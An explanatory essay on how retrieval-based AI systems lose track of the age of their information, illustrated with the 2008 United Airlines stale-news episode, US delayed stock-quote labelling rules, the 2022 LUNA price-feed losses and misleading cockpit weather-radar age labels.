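# How AI systems that look things up should say how old their information is

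## What it means for data to be fresh, and how an AI system loses track of it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, as do research tools for lawyers and many of the agents that companies connect to their own files. One reason for this design is that a language model on its own goes out of date. Its knowledge comes from the text its developers trained it on, which includes little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

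In November 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview*, the AI company's list of its current models, gave June 2026 as the cutoff for all of them. A single date is a simplification, since *Dated Data* (2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a particular source can end well before the advertised cutoff, partly because collections of web pages contain many older copies. Its example is a layperson who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, although the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that state a cutoff earlier than their real one but also invent events from long after their training.

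Retrieval can fetch text newer than the model's training cutoff. But a fetched text may come with several dates or none, and its wording often does not show how old the information is.

### One figure, four times

At 06:00 on Monday, a gauge shows that a reservoir is 41% full. The water company publishes the figure in a bulletin at 11:00. At 16:42, a crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves the bulletin for an AI system's search index. At 08:00 on Tuesday, someone asks the system how full the reservoir is, and the system answers from the saved copy.

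The observation time is 06:00 on Monday, the moment the figure describes. The publication time is 11:00 and the retrieval time is 16:42. If a system answers from a stored copy, the relevant retrieval time is when the copy was made, because the copy cannot contain anything later. The answer time is 08:00 on Tuesday, so the figure is 26 hours old, measured from observation to answer.

| Date shown beside "41% full" | Apparent age | What a reader could wrongly infer |
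|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:00 (answer) | none | The reservoir is 41% full now |
| Monday 16:42 (retrieval) | 15 h 18 min | Someone checked the level on Monday afternoon |
| Monday 11:00 (publication) | 21 h | The gauge showed 41% at 11:00 |
| Monday 06:00 (observation) | 26 h | The level has not moved since, or nobody has a newer reading |

Web archives often copy an article hours after it is published. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) rebuilt a missing stretch of a large news database from web archives. Where the publication time was known to the minute, the median delay between publication and archiving was 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine and 1.2 hours for Common Crawl. In 2.9% of all records, the archived copy was older than the article's recorded publication time. Klimin suggests that extraction errors or later changes to the page may explain this.

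Only the observation time gives the right age, but the reader also needs to know how often the company measures to judge whether a newer figure exists. Monday's figure is the latest available outside the company if it takes one reading a day and publishes at 11:00. But if the company posted 38% on Monday evening, the system has missed a newer figure.

### Stale and superseded

Data are stale when they are too old for their intended use. An engineer deciding on Tuesday morning whether to open a sluice gate may need a reading from the past hour, so the 41% figure is stale for that decision even if the water level has not changed. A journalist writing about a summer of drought can use the same figure all week. Data are superseded when a newer value, rule or finding replaces them. Once the company posts 38%, the 41% figure is wrong as a statement about the present for both the engineer and the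 journalist.

The age of a page doesn't determine whether its facts are current. A page from 1998 can still give the correct year that a bridge opened, while a page published this morning may repeat a population figure that the statistics office replaced three years ago. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that outdated facts pile up on the web as sites and search engines store and redistribute old content. A recent publication date is therefore weak evidence that a fact is current.

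Researchers use the word "stale" loosely. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a paper on the memories of AI agents, calls a memory "stale" when a newer record has withdrawn its content, which is supersession.

Database designers have long distinguished valid time (when a fact is true in the world) from transaction time (when the database recorded it), as *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) recounts. A validity interval is the period during which a statement holds, with a start and, where known, an end. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. "Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe" was true during its interval and false afterwards. If the interval is attached to the statement, it stays true permanently, as a statement about the past.

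### Where the dates go missing

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the usual pipeline. Software splits the documents into passages of a few hundred tokens at most (a token is a word or part of one). An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists. The system converts each question into numbers too and finds the passages whose numbers are closest, often alongside an older method that matches exact words. A re-ranker, a component that reorders search results, may then select among these passages; Anthropic cut 150 to 20 in its tests. The remaining passages go into the model's prompt with the question, and none of these steps requires a date.

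A system can lose track of an article's age when it collects the article. In September 2008 a link to a 2002 article headed "UAL Files for Bankruptcy" appeared among the popular stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's log for the evening of 6 September, in Pacific time. Google's crawler copied the business page at 10:17 and found no such link. It found the link at 10:36 and copied the article 19 seconds later. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes after that. The article had no dateline, but the top of the page showed the current date in Florida, 7 September 2008, and Google indexed the story under the date of the crawl.

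That Monday, an investment letter reported the bankruptcy as news. Shares in United's parent company fell as low as $3, from $12.30 the previous Friday, and Nasdaq let the trades stand, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). The newspaper's owner objected, in a statement quoted by Out-Law News, that the text plainly concerned 2002 and that the readers' comments beneath it were dated 2002. The objection was fair, and it shows that a page can contain evidence of its age even when its date field is wrong.

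The crawl date can be a reasonable guess at the publication date. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) uses it deliberately, because crawlers tend to find new pages soon after they appear. The guess fails for an old page that a crawler finds late. Guessing is still tempting because so many pages lack a usable date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to date 5,565 pieces of web evidence from a collection of fact-checked claims. They recovered a date from the page or its address for about 40%. For another 40.5% they had only the time an archive saved a copy, and for 19.4% they had nothing.

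Even when a page has a date, it can be too early or too late. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) reports the same "last modified" value, 24 April 2005 at 04:29:37, on pages from more than 31,000 web domains in one 2019 crawl, which cannot be a coincidence. Other pages keep an old date while their owners add new text. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,879 pages by asking Google for pages from before a chosen day. A language model judged that about a third of them contained information from after that day, and its judgements exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of a checked sample. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023, so no single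 date could have been right for the whole page.

Next, the system cuts the document into passages, which can separate a statement from the details needed to date it. Anthropic gives the example of a passage from a financial filing: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The company's name and the quarter appear only elsewhere in the filing. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) note in *TEMPS* that phrases such as "earlier this year" similarly mean nothing without the document's date. Anthropic's solution has a model write a sentence or two of context, giving details such as the company and quarter, and attaches it to the passage before indexing. This reduced the share of relevant passages that the search missed from 5.7% to 3.7%, but the experiment did not test whether answers then gave the right period.

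### Why similarity of meaning does not register time

An outdated passage and its current replacement usually describe the same thing in nearly the same words, so their lists of numbers are close together. Yadav gives the example of two notes in an agent's memory, "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a change, "the service runs on port 8080". A question about the port matches both equally well.

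Yadav found that similarity scores barely help to identify a statement that replaces an older one. The usual measure, cosine similarity, approaches 1 as two texts come to mean the same. Among 98 labelled pairs of statements, those that contradicted the original scored 0.812 on average and those that merely restated it scored 0.800. The sample is small and the difference is slight, but the important result is that the two groups' scores overlap. They do so because changing one number in a sentence is a smaller edit than rewording it.

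Murshed tested this with 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as a player's team or the head of a government. The questions asked for the current value without naming it. Search by similarity ranked an outdated version first in 53% of cases. Each fact had an average of 2.1 different values in the collection, so picking at random would give roughly the same result.

The obvious repair is to bring the date into the ranking. Murshed re-sorted the two closest matches by date, and the current version came first for 92.5% of the questions. Grofsky (2025), in *Solving Freshness in RAG*, blends the two considerations in one formula:

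score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

A passage from today gains 0.3 for recency, one from two weeks ago gains 0.15, and one from four weeks ago gains 0.075. Grofsky tested the formula on security logs, in which every event has a timestamp, and it was right on every freshness question. Web pages don't always have a reliable date. In 2008 the United article would have gained almost nothing for recency if the formula had used its true date, but the full 0.3 if it had used the crawl date, so the intended fix would have moved the article up the list. The formula also gives old pages a lower score when they are still correct.

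Browsers and servers also keep copies of web responses in caches to save time. *HTTP Caching*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), sets the rules for reusing them. A response is fresh while its age is below a set lifetime, and stale after that. The standard measures age from when the original server generated the response or last confirmed it. If the water company's server rebuilds the bulletin page at 07:59 on Tuesday, a copy fetched then counts as one minute old at 08:00, even though the reading inside is 26 hours old. If the server sets no lifetime, a cache may estimate one, typically a tenth of the time since the page last changed, so a page unchanged for 100 days would count as fresh for another ten.

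The last point at which a system can lose a date is when it builds the prompt. A model has no clock and receives only the text the system passes to it. For their experiments on outdated documents, Ouyang and colleagues added the current date to the model's instructions and a "last modified" time to every document. Without these, the model has little basis for working out how old a document is, even if the system's database holds every date.

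### What honesty requires

An answer should not leave the reader with a false belief about how current it is. It can do this even if it contains no false date. "The reservoir is 41% full" has no date, yet anyone who reads it on Tuesday morning will take it to describe the level that morning. If the level happens not to have changed since it was measured, the reader's belief is true only by luck, because the answer gave no good reason for it.

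A system can fail the test because no usable date reached the model. It still should not report the information in the present tense. It can say that the date is unknown, and often it can also give the latest date the information could be from. Lu and Setiawan treat an archive's timestamp as an upper bound on a page's creation date, because the page must have existed by the time someone copied it. Similarly, if a copy was saved at 16:42 on Monday, the system can say "41%, from a page saved on Monday afternoon; the reading may be older".

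A system can also have the age of its information and leave it out of the answer. The bulletin's text includes "06:00, Monday", and the passage reaches the model intact, but the model drops the time to make its sentence cleaner. Developers have to fix this through how they train and instruct the model, because better data would not help.

The answer may also state a wrong age, such as "41% as of 08:00 today". This is the worst of the three for the reader, because a careful person might check an answer with no date but would see no reason to check one that has a date. The United story carried a wrong date, and pilots relied on a cockpit weather display whose age label was wrong.

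All three differ from hallucination, in which a model produces a claim that no source supports. In stale retrieval the model may copy its source perfectly. The bulletin exists, the link works, and the figure is 41% in both places, so checking the answer against its source will not reveal the problem. *TEMPS* calls such answers "factually correct but contextually misleading". Catching a superseded figure requires comparing its source with a later one, or at least with the current date. Yadav tested a memory system that used a second model to check the relevance of the search results, and the system answered between 35% and 65% of questions correctly on four sets of changed facts. Yadav's own system, which retires a value as soon as a newer one contradicts it, reached 95% to 100%, though on short, uniform statements that make contradictions easy to detect.

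A model can also make both kinds of error in one sentence, for example by copying the figure from Monday's reading and inventing the date "as of this morning."

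## Delayed stock quotes and the rules for labelling them

Many free finance websites show share prices that are at least 15 minutes old. US stock exchanges charge for newer prices but let websites show older ones for little or nothing, provided that readers see a notice of the delay. The exchanges' contracts cover how to word the notice, where to put it and who has to show it.

### From the trade to the free page

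Suppose that at 10:02 someone sells 100 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) for $50.00 each. The shares trade on many exchanges, so each exchange sends its trades and quotes (offers to buy or sell at a stated price) to a central processor, which merges them into a consolidated feed. Three agreements among the exchanges govern such feeds, according to an order on data fees from the US markets regulator, the SEC (2026). The CTA Plan covers trades in shares listed on NYSE and the smaller exchanges, and the CQ Plan covers quotes for those shares. The UTP Plan covers both trades and quotes for shares listed on Nasdaq.

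A vendor, a company that resells market data, receives the $50.00 price almost at once. The processor for NYSE-listed shares sends out data only in real time, so the vendor creates the delay by holding the price back. The website can show it from 10:17.

Under the CTA Plan's *Delayed Market Data (Network A and Network B) Policy*, the 15 minutes run from when the markets first release the information. The delay can therefore be much shorter than the age of the price. If a share trades at $50.00 at 10:02 and not again until 13:40, the page will still show $50.00 at 13:50, when that price is 3 hours and 48 minutes old. A notice that prices are 15 minutes late is still correct, because $50.00 was the last reported price at 13:35. The delay and the age are nearly equal for a share that trades every second, but if a share seldom trades, the reader also needs the time of the trade.

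The CTA Plan also lets vendors show real-time trading volume beside delayed prices. If prices are delayed by 15 minutes, the day's volume shown at 13:50 could already include a trade made at 13:40, whose price won't appear until 13:55. A single notice at the top of the page about the age of its "data" would therefore be wrong for either the prices or the volume.

### Wording and placement of the notice

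The CTA Plan requires every device that displays delayed prices to show a conspicuous statement that the information "has been delayed for not less than the Delay Period". The same statement must appear in advertisements and contracts for the service. Vendors must submit examples of their notice in advance, in the service description they file with NYSE. The stated aim is to prevent anyone from being misled about the delay.

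The label "Prices Delayed 15 Minutes" is acceptable on its own, but "All Prices Delayed" is acceptable only with the time of the trade, shown either beside each price or once for a whole page. This condition makes sense because "delayed" alone could mean minutes or days. One time for a whole page is a weaker safeguard than a time beside each price, because the shares on the page will have last traded at different times.

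The UTP Plan's *UTP Data Policies* (2018) are more specific about placement and less strict about wording. The message must be prominent on every display, for example at or near the top of the page. The rule also covers wall boards, mobile devices and telephone services that read prices aloud. On a ticker, a moving strip of prices, the message must recur at least every 90 seconds so that people who start watching partway through soon see it. The UTP Plan accepts "Delayed Data" without a number or a trade time.

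Exchanges also sell feeds of their own activity, separate from the consolidated feed. Nasdaq's *US Equities and Options Data Policies* (2022) cover these feeds and set the same placement rules as the UTP Plan, including the 90-second rule and the rule for voice services.

| Rules | Data covered | Examples of accepted wording |
|---|---|---|
| CTA Plan | Consolidated data, shares listed on NYSE and smaller exchanges | "Prices Delayed 15 Minutes"; "All Prices Delayed" with the time of the trade |
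| UTP Plan | Consolidated data, shares listed on Nasdaq | "Data Delayed 15 minutes"; "Del-15"; "Delayed Data" |
| Nasdaq | Nasdaq's own feeds | "Data Delayed 15 minutes"; "Del-15"; "Data Delayed until Midnight CET" |

The delay on a quote varies by exchange, so a reader who assumes that "delayed" means 15 minutes will sometimes be wrong. Interactive Brokers' *Delayed Market Data Timing*, a list for the broker's customers, gives 10 minutes for the Chicago futures exchanges, 15 for London and 20 for Tokyo, and adds that further delays may occur without notice. This is a good reason to put the number of minutes in the label and to treat it as a minimum.

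The CTA policy's footer is dated February 2016, but the text mentions NYSE American, an exchange that took that name in 2017, so somebody edited the policy without changing the date. It was still in use in January 2025, when IEX (2025), another US exchange, cited it in a filing as the CTA's rule on delayed data. A single CT Plan should replace the existing plans for consolidated data on April 1, 2027, according to DataCT's *New Agreements Required for Tape A, B and C Market Data* (2026), a notice from the company that will administer the new system. The old agreements stay in force until then. The new plan brings new policies and contracts but leaves the feeds unchanged.

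### Who has to show the notice

The duty to show the notice comes from contracts, so it binds only those who sign one. In the CTA Plan's standard agreement, each vendor acknowledges that the exchanges own an interest in their data. That interest does not expire, which gives the exchanges a basis for attaching conditions to old prices.

Anyone who receives the data to pass them on must sign the agreement with NYSE, even if the data are already delayed. Suppose vendor A sells a delayed feed to website B, which designs the pages readers see. B needs its own agreement with NYSE, and A must get NYSE's approval before it turns on the feed. NYSE therefore has a direct contract with B and does not have to rely on A to enforce the rule.

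People who view delayed prices on a vendor's service don't have to sign an agreement with the exchanges, although most people who view real-time prices do. The vendor is still responsible for the delay notice, and under the CTA Plan it is also expected to make its subscribers comply. Under the UTP Plan, a vendor that breaks the policies risks penalties or the loss of its service.

The chain has some deliberate gaps. A newspaper that takes delayed data only to print stock tables does not have to sign the CTA agreement, and the UTP Plan waives its agreement for companies that receive a feed of end-of-day prices. Both exemptions seem fairly harmless, because a printed newspaper carries a date and a closing price normally appears with its day. There is a larger gap when somebody reads a price on a free page and repeats it elsewhere. A blogger who does this has no contract with the exchange, and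 neither does an AI assistant that repeats the price without the notice.

### When a notice is not enough

Readers who see a delay notice have to judge whether the old price is good enough for their purpose. US regulation is stricter about prices shown to people who are about to trade. Rule 603(c) of the SEC's Regulation NMS, known as the Vendor Display Rule, applies wherever a vendor or broker shows price information "in a context in which a trading or order-routing decision can be implemented". The display must then include the most recent trade and the best current bid and offer across all markets, with the size and exchange of each quote.

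FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-52*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes a dispute over what the rule covers. In February 2015 the exchange company BATS asked the SEC's staff for assurance that a broker's representative could use its data feed when telling a customer the price of a share. The feed was in real time but covered only BATS's own four exchanges. BATS argued that this would not harm the customer, because the system that carried out any resulting order would use data from the whole market, and the broker would still owe the customer the best available execution.

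The staff refused on July 22, 2015. They said the rule covered the conversation because a customer could use the quoted price to assess the current market or judge the quality of a trade. The refusal protects the customer's understanding of the market, even when the order would have been handled properly.

The BATS case also shows that recent data can give a false picture of the present. Suppose the lowest asking price for a share is $50.02 on NYSE and $50.05 on the BATS exchanges. A representative who reads $50.05 from the BATS feed has a price that is only moments old, but the customer could get a better one on NYSE. An AI system has the same problem if it retrieves an up-to-date page from one source and reports its figure as if it covered the whole market.

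Some brokers don't offer delayed prices where the rules are strict. Interactive Brokers no longer offers delayed quotes on US shares to clients of its US firm, citing "regulatory requirements" without naming the rule. It still offers delayed quotes from many foreign exchanges, but warns that they are indicative and may not be suitable for trading.

### "Delayed" as a price category

The definition of "delayed" also affects who pays for market data. IEX charged nothing for delayed data, which it used to define as data it had released at least 15 milliseconds earlier. Anyone willing to wait that long could get IEX prices from a vendor without paying IEX. On January 22, 2025, the exchange filed a change that raised the minimum delay to 15 minutes, which it planned to apply from February 1. The Federal Register (2025) published the notice on February 3.

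IEX's *Investors Exchange Fee Schedule* defines real-time data as data that someone accesses, uses or distributes less than 15 minutes after release. The old cutoff was 15 milliseconds, so the new one is 60,000 times as long. A price that IEX released one second or 14 minutes earlier was "delayed" under the old definition and is "real-time" under the new one.

IEX said it made the change because vendors could supply nearly real-time data without paying the exchange, whose fees recovered only about 27% of the cost of providing the data. The fees stayed at $500 a month for the best prices and $2,500 for a fuller view of the orders. But firms that had been receiving data between 15 milliseconds and 15 minutes old for free now had to pay or accept a longer delay. IEX also said that the new boundary matched the practice of the other exchanges and that it expected no material gain in revenue.

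Nasdaq's price list defines "real-time" even more broadly. Trade records from its Last Sale feed count as delayed after 15 minutes, but data from TotalView, its detailed feed of orders waiting to trade, count as real-time until midnight. Nasdaq therefore bills a 10:00 record of those orders as real-time data even if it is sent to a customer at 16:00.

The notices are true, even if they also serve as a sales device, and the exchanges' commercial interest probably helps to keep them true. An exchange loses money if a vendor gives away real-time prices labelled as delayed, and the CTA Plan reserves the right to inspect vendors' records to check that they have separated real-time customers from delayed ones. But an exchange has less to gain from making sure that readers know when a trade took place, and the UTP Plan's acceptance of a bare "Delayed Data" label is consistent with this. An AI system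 that receives a field marked "real-time" needs the timestamp to tell how old the price is, because the label doesn't guarantee that the price is only seconds old.

### The LUNA price feed in May 2022

A program that acts on prices without a person watching must check how old each price is, because a notice at the top of a page is no use to it. In May 2022 two lending services lost millions of dollars because their software kept treating an old price as current.

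The services, Venus Protocol and Blizz Finance, ran on blockchains, shared ledgers that can also run programs. Their users deposited one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrowed others against it, up to a limit that depended on the collateral's value. Both services valued the collateral using Chainlink, a network that copies outside data such as prices onto blockchains. Chainlink's *Getting Historical Data* explains that a feed updates only when the price has moved by more than a set amount, called the deviation threshold, or, if the price stays within that range, after a fixed time, called the heartbeat.

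The cryptocurrency LUNA had peaked at almost $120 just over a month earlier. According to Venus Protocol's own account of the incident, the LUNA feed reached a price floor and stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on Thursday, May 12. Venus kept lending as the market price continued to fall. Its team noticed the difference four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01, and paused the whole service at about 15:15.

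In the meantime, people had bought LUNA cheaply and deposited it at the old price. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) quotes Venus's first statement, which described two accounts that had deposited 230 million LUNA. The accounts borrowed around $13.5 million against this deposit, which was worth more than $24 million at the old price of $0.107 but $2.3 million at the market price of $0.01. Venus later identified three accounts and put its shortfall at about $14.2 million.

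The loss at Blizz is less certain. The Record reports more than $8.3 million, while DefiLlama's *LUNA Collapse in May 2022* gives $6 million. Blizz's closing statement supports the lower figure. It valued the service's LUNA at around $1.5 million, or 25% of its holdings before the attack, which implies a total of about $6 million. According to the anonymous account in Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, the attack wasn't stopped in time because of a timelock, a built-in waiting period before changes take effect.

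Chainlink replied that an automatic circuit breaker, meant to protect against sudden crashes and manipulation, had stopped the feed without manual intervention. It had also reminded some users to pause their services. Rekt argues that Chainlink should have lowered the floor once LUNA was clearly not going to recover, and that the lending services should have had their own safeguards.

### The maximum-age check

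Every price comes with the information needed for one such safeguard. Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference* shows that a program asking for the latest price also receives a value called "updatedAt". Ackee's *Chainlink Data Feeds*, a guide from a firm that audits blockchain software, explains that this is the time of the block (a batch of ledger entries) that recorded the update. It is a publication time, in the terms used for the reservoir, and is slightly later than the market prices behind the update.

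The check takes one line:

use the price only if (current time − updatedAt) ≤ maximum age

The heartbeat helps in choosing the maximum. If a feed updates at least once an hour even when the price is steady, a price that is 65 minutes old means the feed has missed an update. Without a heartbeat, a program can't distinguish a price that hasn't changed from a feed that has stopped. A share-price page has the same problem, because its "delayed 15 minutes" notice looks the same whether nobody has traded for three hours or the page has stopped updating.

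If the LUNA feed had a one-hour heartbeat, a 65-minute limit on the age of prices would have made Venus's software refuse the $0.107 price from 10:25, almost three hours before the team noticed anything and nearly five hours before the pause. Borrowers would still have had about an hour to exploit the old price. With a 24-hour heartbeat and a matching limit, the software would not have rejected the price at all that day. A limit based on the heartbeat also suits quiet markets better than a crash, when large price moves should trigger updates far more often.

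Chainlink has advised developers to use updatedAt to check that an answer is recent enough for their application. It also told them to set an alert for answers close to the feed's minimum or maximum. A feed that kept reporting its minimum with new timestamps would pass every age check, even if the price was wrong. The LUNA feed's last price of $0.107 was slightly above the $0.10 minimum that Rekt reports. This suggests that updates had stopped, as Venus describes, and that an age check with a suitable limit would have worked.

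The limit can also go out of date. In April 2026 Chainlink announced shorter heartbeats for nine feeds on one blockchain, including those for bitcoin and ether. A program that kept its old limit would still accept prices after the feed had missed an update under the new schedule.

The check can also fail when it receives the wrong kind of time value. Zellic's *Api3Aggregator returns a duration for the updatedAt field*, a finding from a software audit, describes a component that reported a price's age where other programs expected the time of its update. These programs count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so they would read an age of 300 seconds as five minutes past midnight on January 1, 1970. A future setup that used the component would have rejected a good price as decades old and switched to a worse source. The developers fixed the fault.

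After the losses, Venus promised to monitor its feeds, switch to a second source if a feed stopped or differed too much from the market price, and pause the affected market if there was no second source. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin, Venus later built a system that can draw on four types of price source and tests whether a price is trustworthy before using it. Comparing sources can expose a wrong price that has a recent timestamp, unless the sources all depend on the same faulty data.

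## Weather radar in the cockpit: an age label that misled pilots

Many light aircraft have a screen that shows rain and storms on a map, and the picture's age in minutes. The age counts from when a company assembled the picture, which is often several minutes after the radars detected the rain. In 2012 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, warned pilots about the difference after two crashes that killed eight people.

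### From the radar to the screen

The US has about 160 ground weather radars in a network called NEXRAD. Each one sweeps the sky at a series of angles, which takes several minutes. A weather company or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects the data from all the sites and merges them into one map, called a mosaic. Satellites or ground stations then transmit the mosaic to aircraft. Each of these steps makes the image older, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots.

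The radars scan at different times and rates, so a mosaic contains weather of several ages. A new mosaic may include a site's old data if nothing newer has arrived. According to Garmin's *Weather Product Age*, a page from its cockpit display manuals, the provider gives the whole image a single time, and the display counts the age from that. In the terms used for the reservoir, the label is based on the publication time instead of the observation time.

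The FAA's broadcast service, FIS-B, shows how hard it can be to tell when a newer image exists. *Use of Flight Deck Displays of Digital Weather and Aeronautical Information* (FAA, 2024) gives the interval between new national mosaics as 15 minutes. A later table in the FAA's manual for pilots (2024) gives it as two minutes, but the service still transmits the national image only every 15 minutes. A pilot who knew only the two-minute figure would expect a much newer picture than the aircraft receives.

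A full set of FIS-B radar data can also take about ten minutes to arrive, according to Garmin's *NEXRAD (FIS-B)*. Until then, the display shades areas without data greyish purple, so pilots can tell missing data from dry weather.

### One image from scan to glance

On December 19, 2011, a Piper PA-32 with five people aboard broke up in a storm near Bryan, Texas. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash works out the age of one satellite image by matching it to the radar scan it most resembled. The scan began at 21:37:42. The provider stamped the mosaic 21:45, and creating and sending the data took another 1 minute 4 seconds. The last row of the table assumes a pilot looks at the screen three minutes later.

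| Event | Time | Real age of the weather | Age on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar starts its scan | 21:37:42 | 0 | no image yet |
| The provider stamps the mosaic | 21:45:00 | 7 min 18 s | no image yet |
| The image reaches the cockpit | 21:46:04 | 8 min 22 s | 1 min |
| The pilot looks at it | 21:49:04 | 11 min 22 s | 4 min |

The relationship is simple:

real age = displayed age + (stamp time − scan time)

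For this image the term in brackets is 7 minutes 18 seconds, and it stays the same while the image is on the screen. But the pilot sees only the displayed age, and the gap varies from one mosaic to the next, so the pilot can't correct the age by adding a fixed number of minutes.

The pilot near Bryan probably never saw this image, because controllers lost radar contact with the aircraft at 21:44, but the images just before it had similar gaps. The report's summary describes the weather on the display as only "a couple of minutes" old, which conflicts with the report's own detailed calculation. The calculation is more convincing because it gives the times it uses.

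AOPA's *It's later than you think* points out that an aircraft of this type can fly 15 miles in eight minutes. The storms near Bryan were moving at 45 knots, so they would cover about six nautical miles in that time. If an aircraft and a storm are approaching each other, that is enough to close the 20-mile gap AOPA recommends.

### The alert and the two crashes

In Safety Alert SA-017, issued in June 2012 and revised in 2015, the NTSB warned pilots that the weather in a mosaic is always older than the displayed age. In extreme cases, the difference could reach 15 minutes for satellite services and 20 minutes for FIS-B. Pilots' guides and providers' websites already mentioned delays, but the NTSB had found none that explained how much older the weather could be than its displayed age.

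In the Bryan crash, the last three images should each have shown an age of one minute when they arrived, but the weather in them was about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The images showed the aircraft clear of the rain when it was flying into a growing shower.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's inadvertent encounter with severe weather. It listed his or her reliance on outdated radar information as a contributing factor, but did not single out the label. The pilot had other reasons for caution. The manual for the GPS unit that displayed the images restricted them to long-range planning because they were not in real time. At 21:42 a controller also warned the pilot of heavy weather ahead and suggested a turn. Approach controllers see the weather almost in real time, according to the NTSB's *Thunderstorm Encounters* (2006), so this controller probably had a newer picture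 than the pilot.

The earlier crash happened near Brownsville, Tennessee, on March 25, 2010. An air ambulance helicopter had delivered a patient and was flying back to its base before dawn when it met the front of a line of thunderstorms. The pilot and two nurses died. The cockpit display had received one radar image during the flight, about halfway through. Its label showed an age of about one minute, but the weather was about five minutes old. The image showed the storm seven miles from the base, but the storm was crossing the base at about that time. At 61 knots, the line would have covered about five nautical miles in five minutes, which accounts for most of the error.

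According to *Aviation Accident Summary ERA10MA188*, the NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's decision to fly into approaching bad weather when the helicopter could have stayed at the hospital. Its probable cause does not mention the label. Before taking off, the pilot had told a colleague that there were about 18 minutes to beat the storm. The cockpit image arrived after that, so its label cannot have caused the decision to leave, although a correct label might have led the pilot to turn back.

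The colleague at the base had a misleading picture too. In the last few minutes of the flight, a computer there showed the storm about 18 miles away, a distance it would have needed at least 15 minutes to cover. Either that picture was also old or dangerous winds were well ahead of the rain. The colleague had earlier estimated the front's speed at about 25 miles an hour, but the storms were moving at about 70. With an error that large, the colleague would have gotten the arrival time wrong even with a correct age label.

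### Crashes after the alert

Pilots continued to crash while relying on these images. In May 2015, two people died near Saltville, Virginia, when their aircraft flew into a developing rain shower. The NTSB said the pilot's reliance on "weather technologies with known limitations and processing delays" contributed to the crash. In March 2020, three people died near Bishop, Georgia, and the NTSB again named reliance on outdated weather information as a contributing factor. Both reports reprint much of the 2012 alert.

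The Bishop pilot was trying to fly through a line of showers, probably using the display. "I got a gap I can go straight through," the pilot told a controller, who replied that moderate rain began about a mile ahead. The newest image the pilot could have had when turning north at 16:30 was stamped 16:24, and the NTSB estimated its delay from the start of the radar scan at 6 to 12 minutes. Meanwhile, new showers had been filling the gaps.

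A correct label would probably not have prevented the Saltville crash. The shower formed at about the time the aircraft reached it, too late for any transmitted image to show it. The pilot had also read the forecasts for only the southern half of the route.

The label may not have been decisive either in an accident near Macon, Mississippi, on May 31, 2012, less than three weeks before the alert. According to the NTSB, the image the pilot was probably using had a displayed age of six to seven minutes by the time of the crash. It showed the aircraft clear of rain when the pilot was in a heavy thunderstorm. The pilot could therefore see that the image was several minutes old, and still used it to look for a way between the storms.

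In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, Roger Cox, a former senior NTSB investigator, counts 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentions NEXRAD. He doesn't say how many happened after the alert, and even yearly counts would have to be compared with the number of flights that used the displays, so these figures can't show whether the alert reduced the risk. But Cox thinks it unlikely that any current pilot is unaware of the delay, which suggests that the remaining accidents have more to do with pilots failing to apply what they know about the delay than with not knowing about it.

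One reason may be that moving storms are hard to judge from a map. In *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight*, Knecht and Frazier (2015) showed pilots a loop of simulated radar images and measured how well they judged the distance between their planned route and the worst weather. Pilots did much worse when the weather moved, whether it moved quickly or slowly and whether the gaps were opening or closing. Knecht and Frazier concluded that training alone might not be enough and suggested that displays should show how far the aircraft and the storms could travel in the next half hour.

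A general warning also doesn't tell pilots how old a particular radar picture is. A pilot who has read SA-017 and sees "1 min" on a FIS-B display knows only that the oldest weather in the picture could be from just over one minute to 21 minutes old. An AI assistant's standing notice that its answers may be out of date has the same weakness, because the notice is identical whether an answer is based on this morning's data or last year's.

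### Better age labels

The FAA now advises pilots to assume that the weather is at least seven to eight minutes older than the time stamp. The rule is easy to apply. It is cautious for an image like the one at Brownsville, where the difference was about four minutes, but too optimistic for the extreme cases in the alert.

Garmin's displays show the age in white until it reaches half of the product's expiry time, and then in amber. When the image expires, the display removes it and shows dashes instead of an age. FIS-B radar images expire after 30 minutes, so their label turns amber at 15. Removing the image is a stronger safeguard than a notice because it doesn't depend on the pilot's judgement. But the count starts when the provider compiles the mosaic. If the oldest weather in the mosaic were already 20 minutes old at that point, it would be 34 minutes old when the label showed 14 minutes,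 and the label would still be white.

A mosaic has no single observation time, so a better label would need a rule for choosing one. The age of the oldest scan would be the safest choice. It would overstate the age of most of the picture, but no part would be older than the age shown.

When one of its products becomes unavailable, FIS-B also starts broadcasting a message about it within 30 seconds. A page of delayed share prices usually has no equivalent message.

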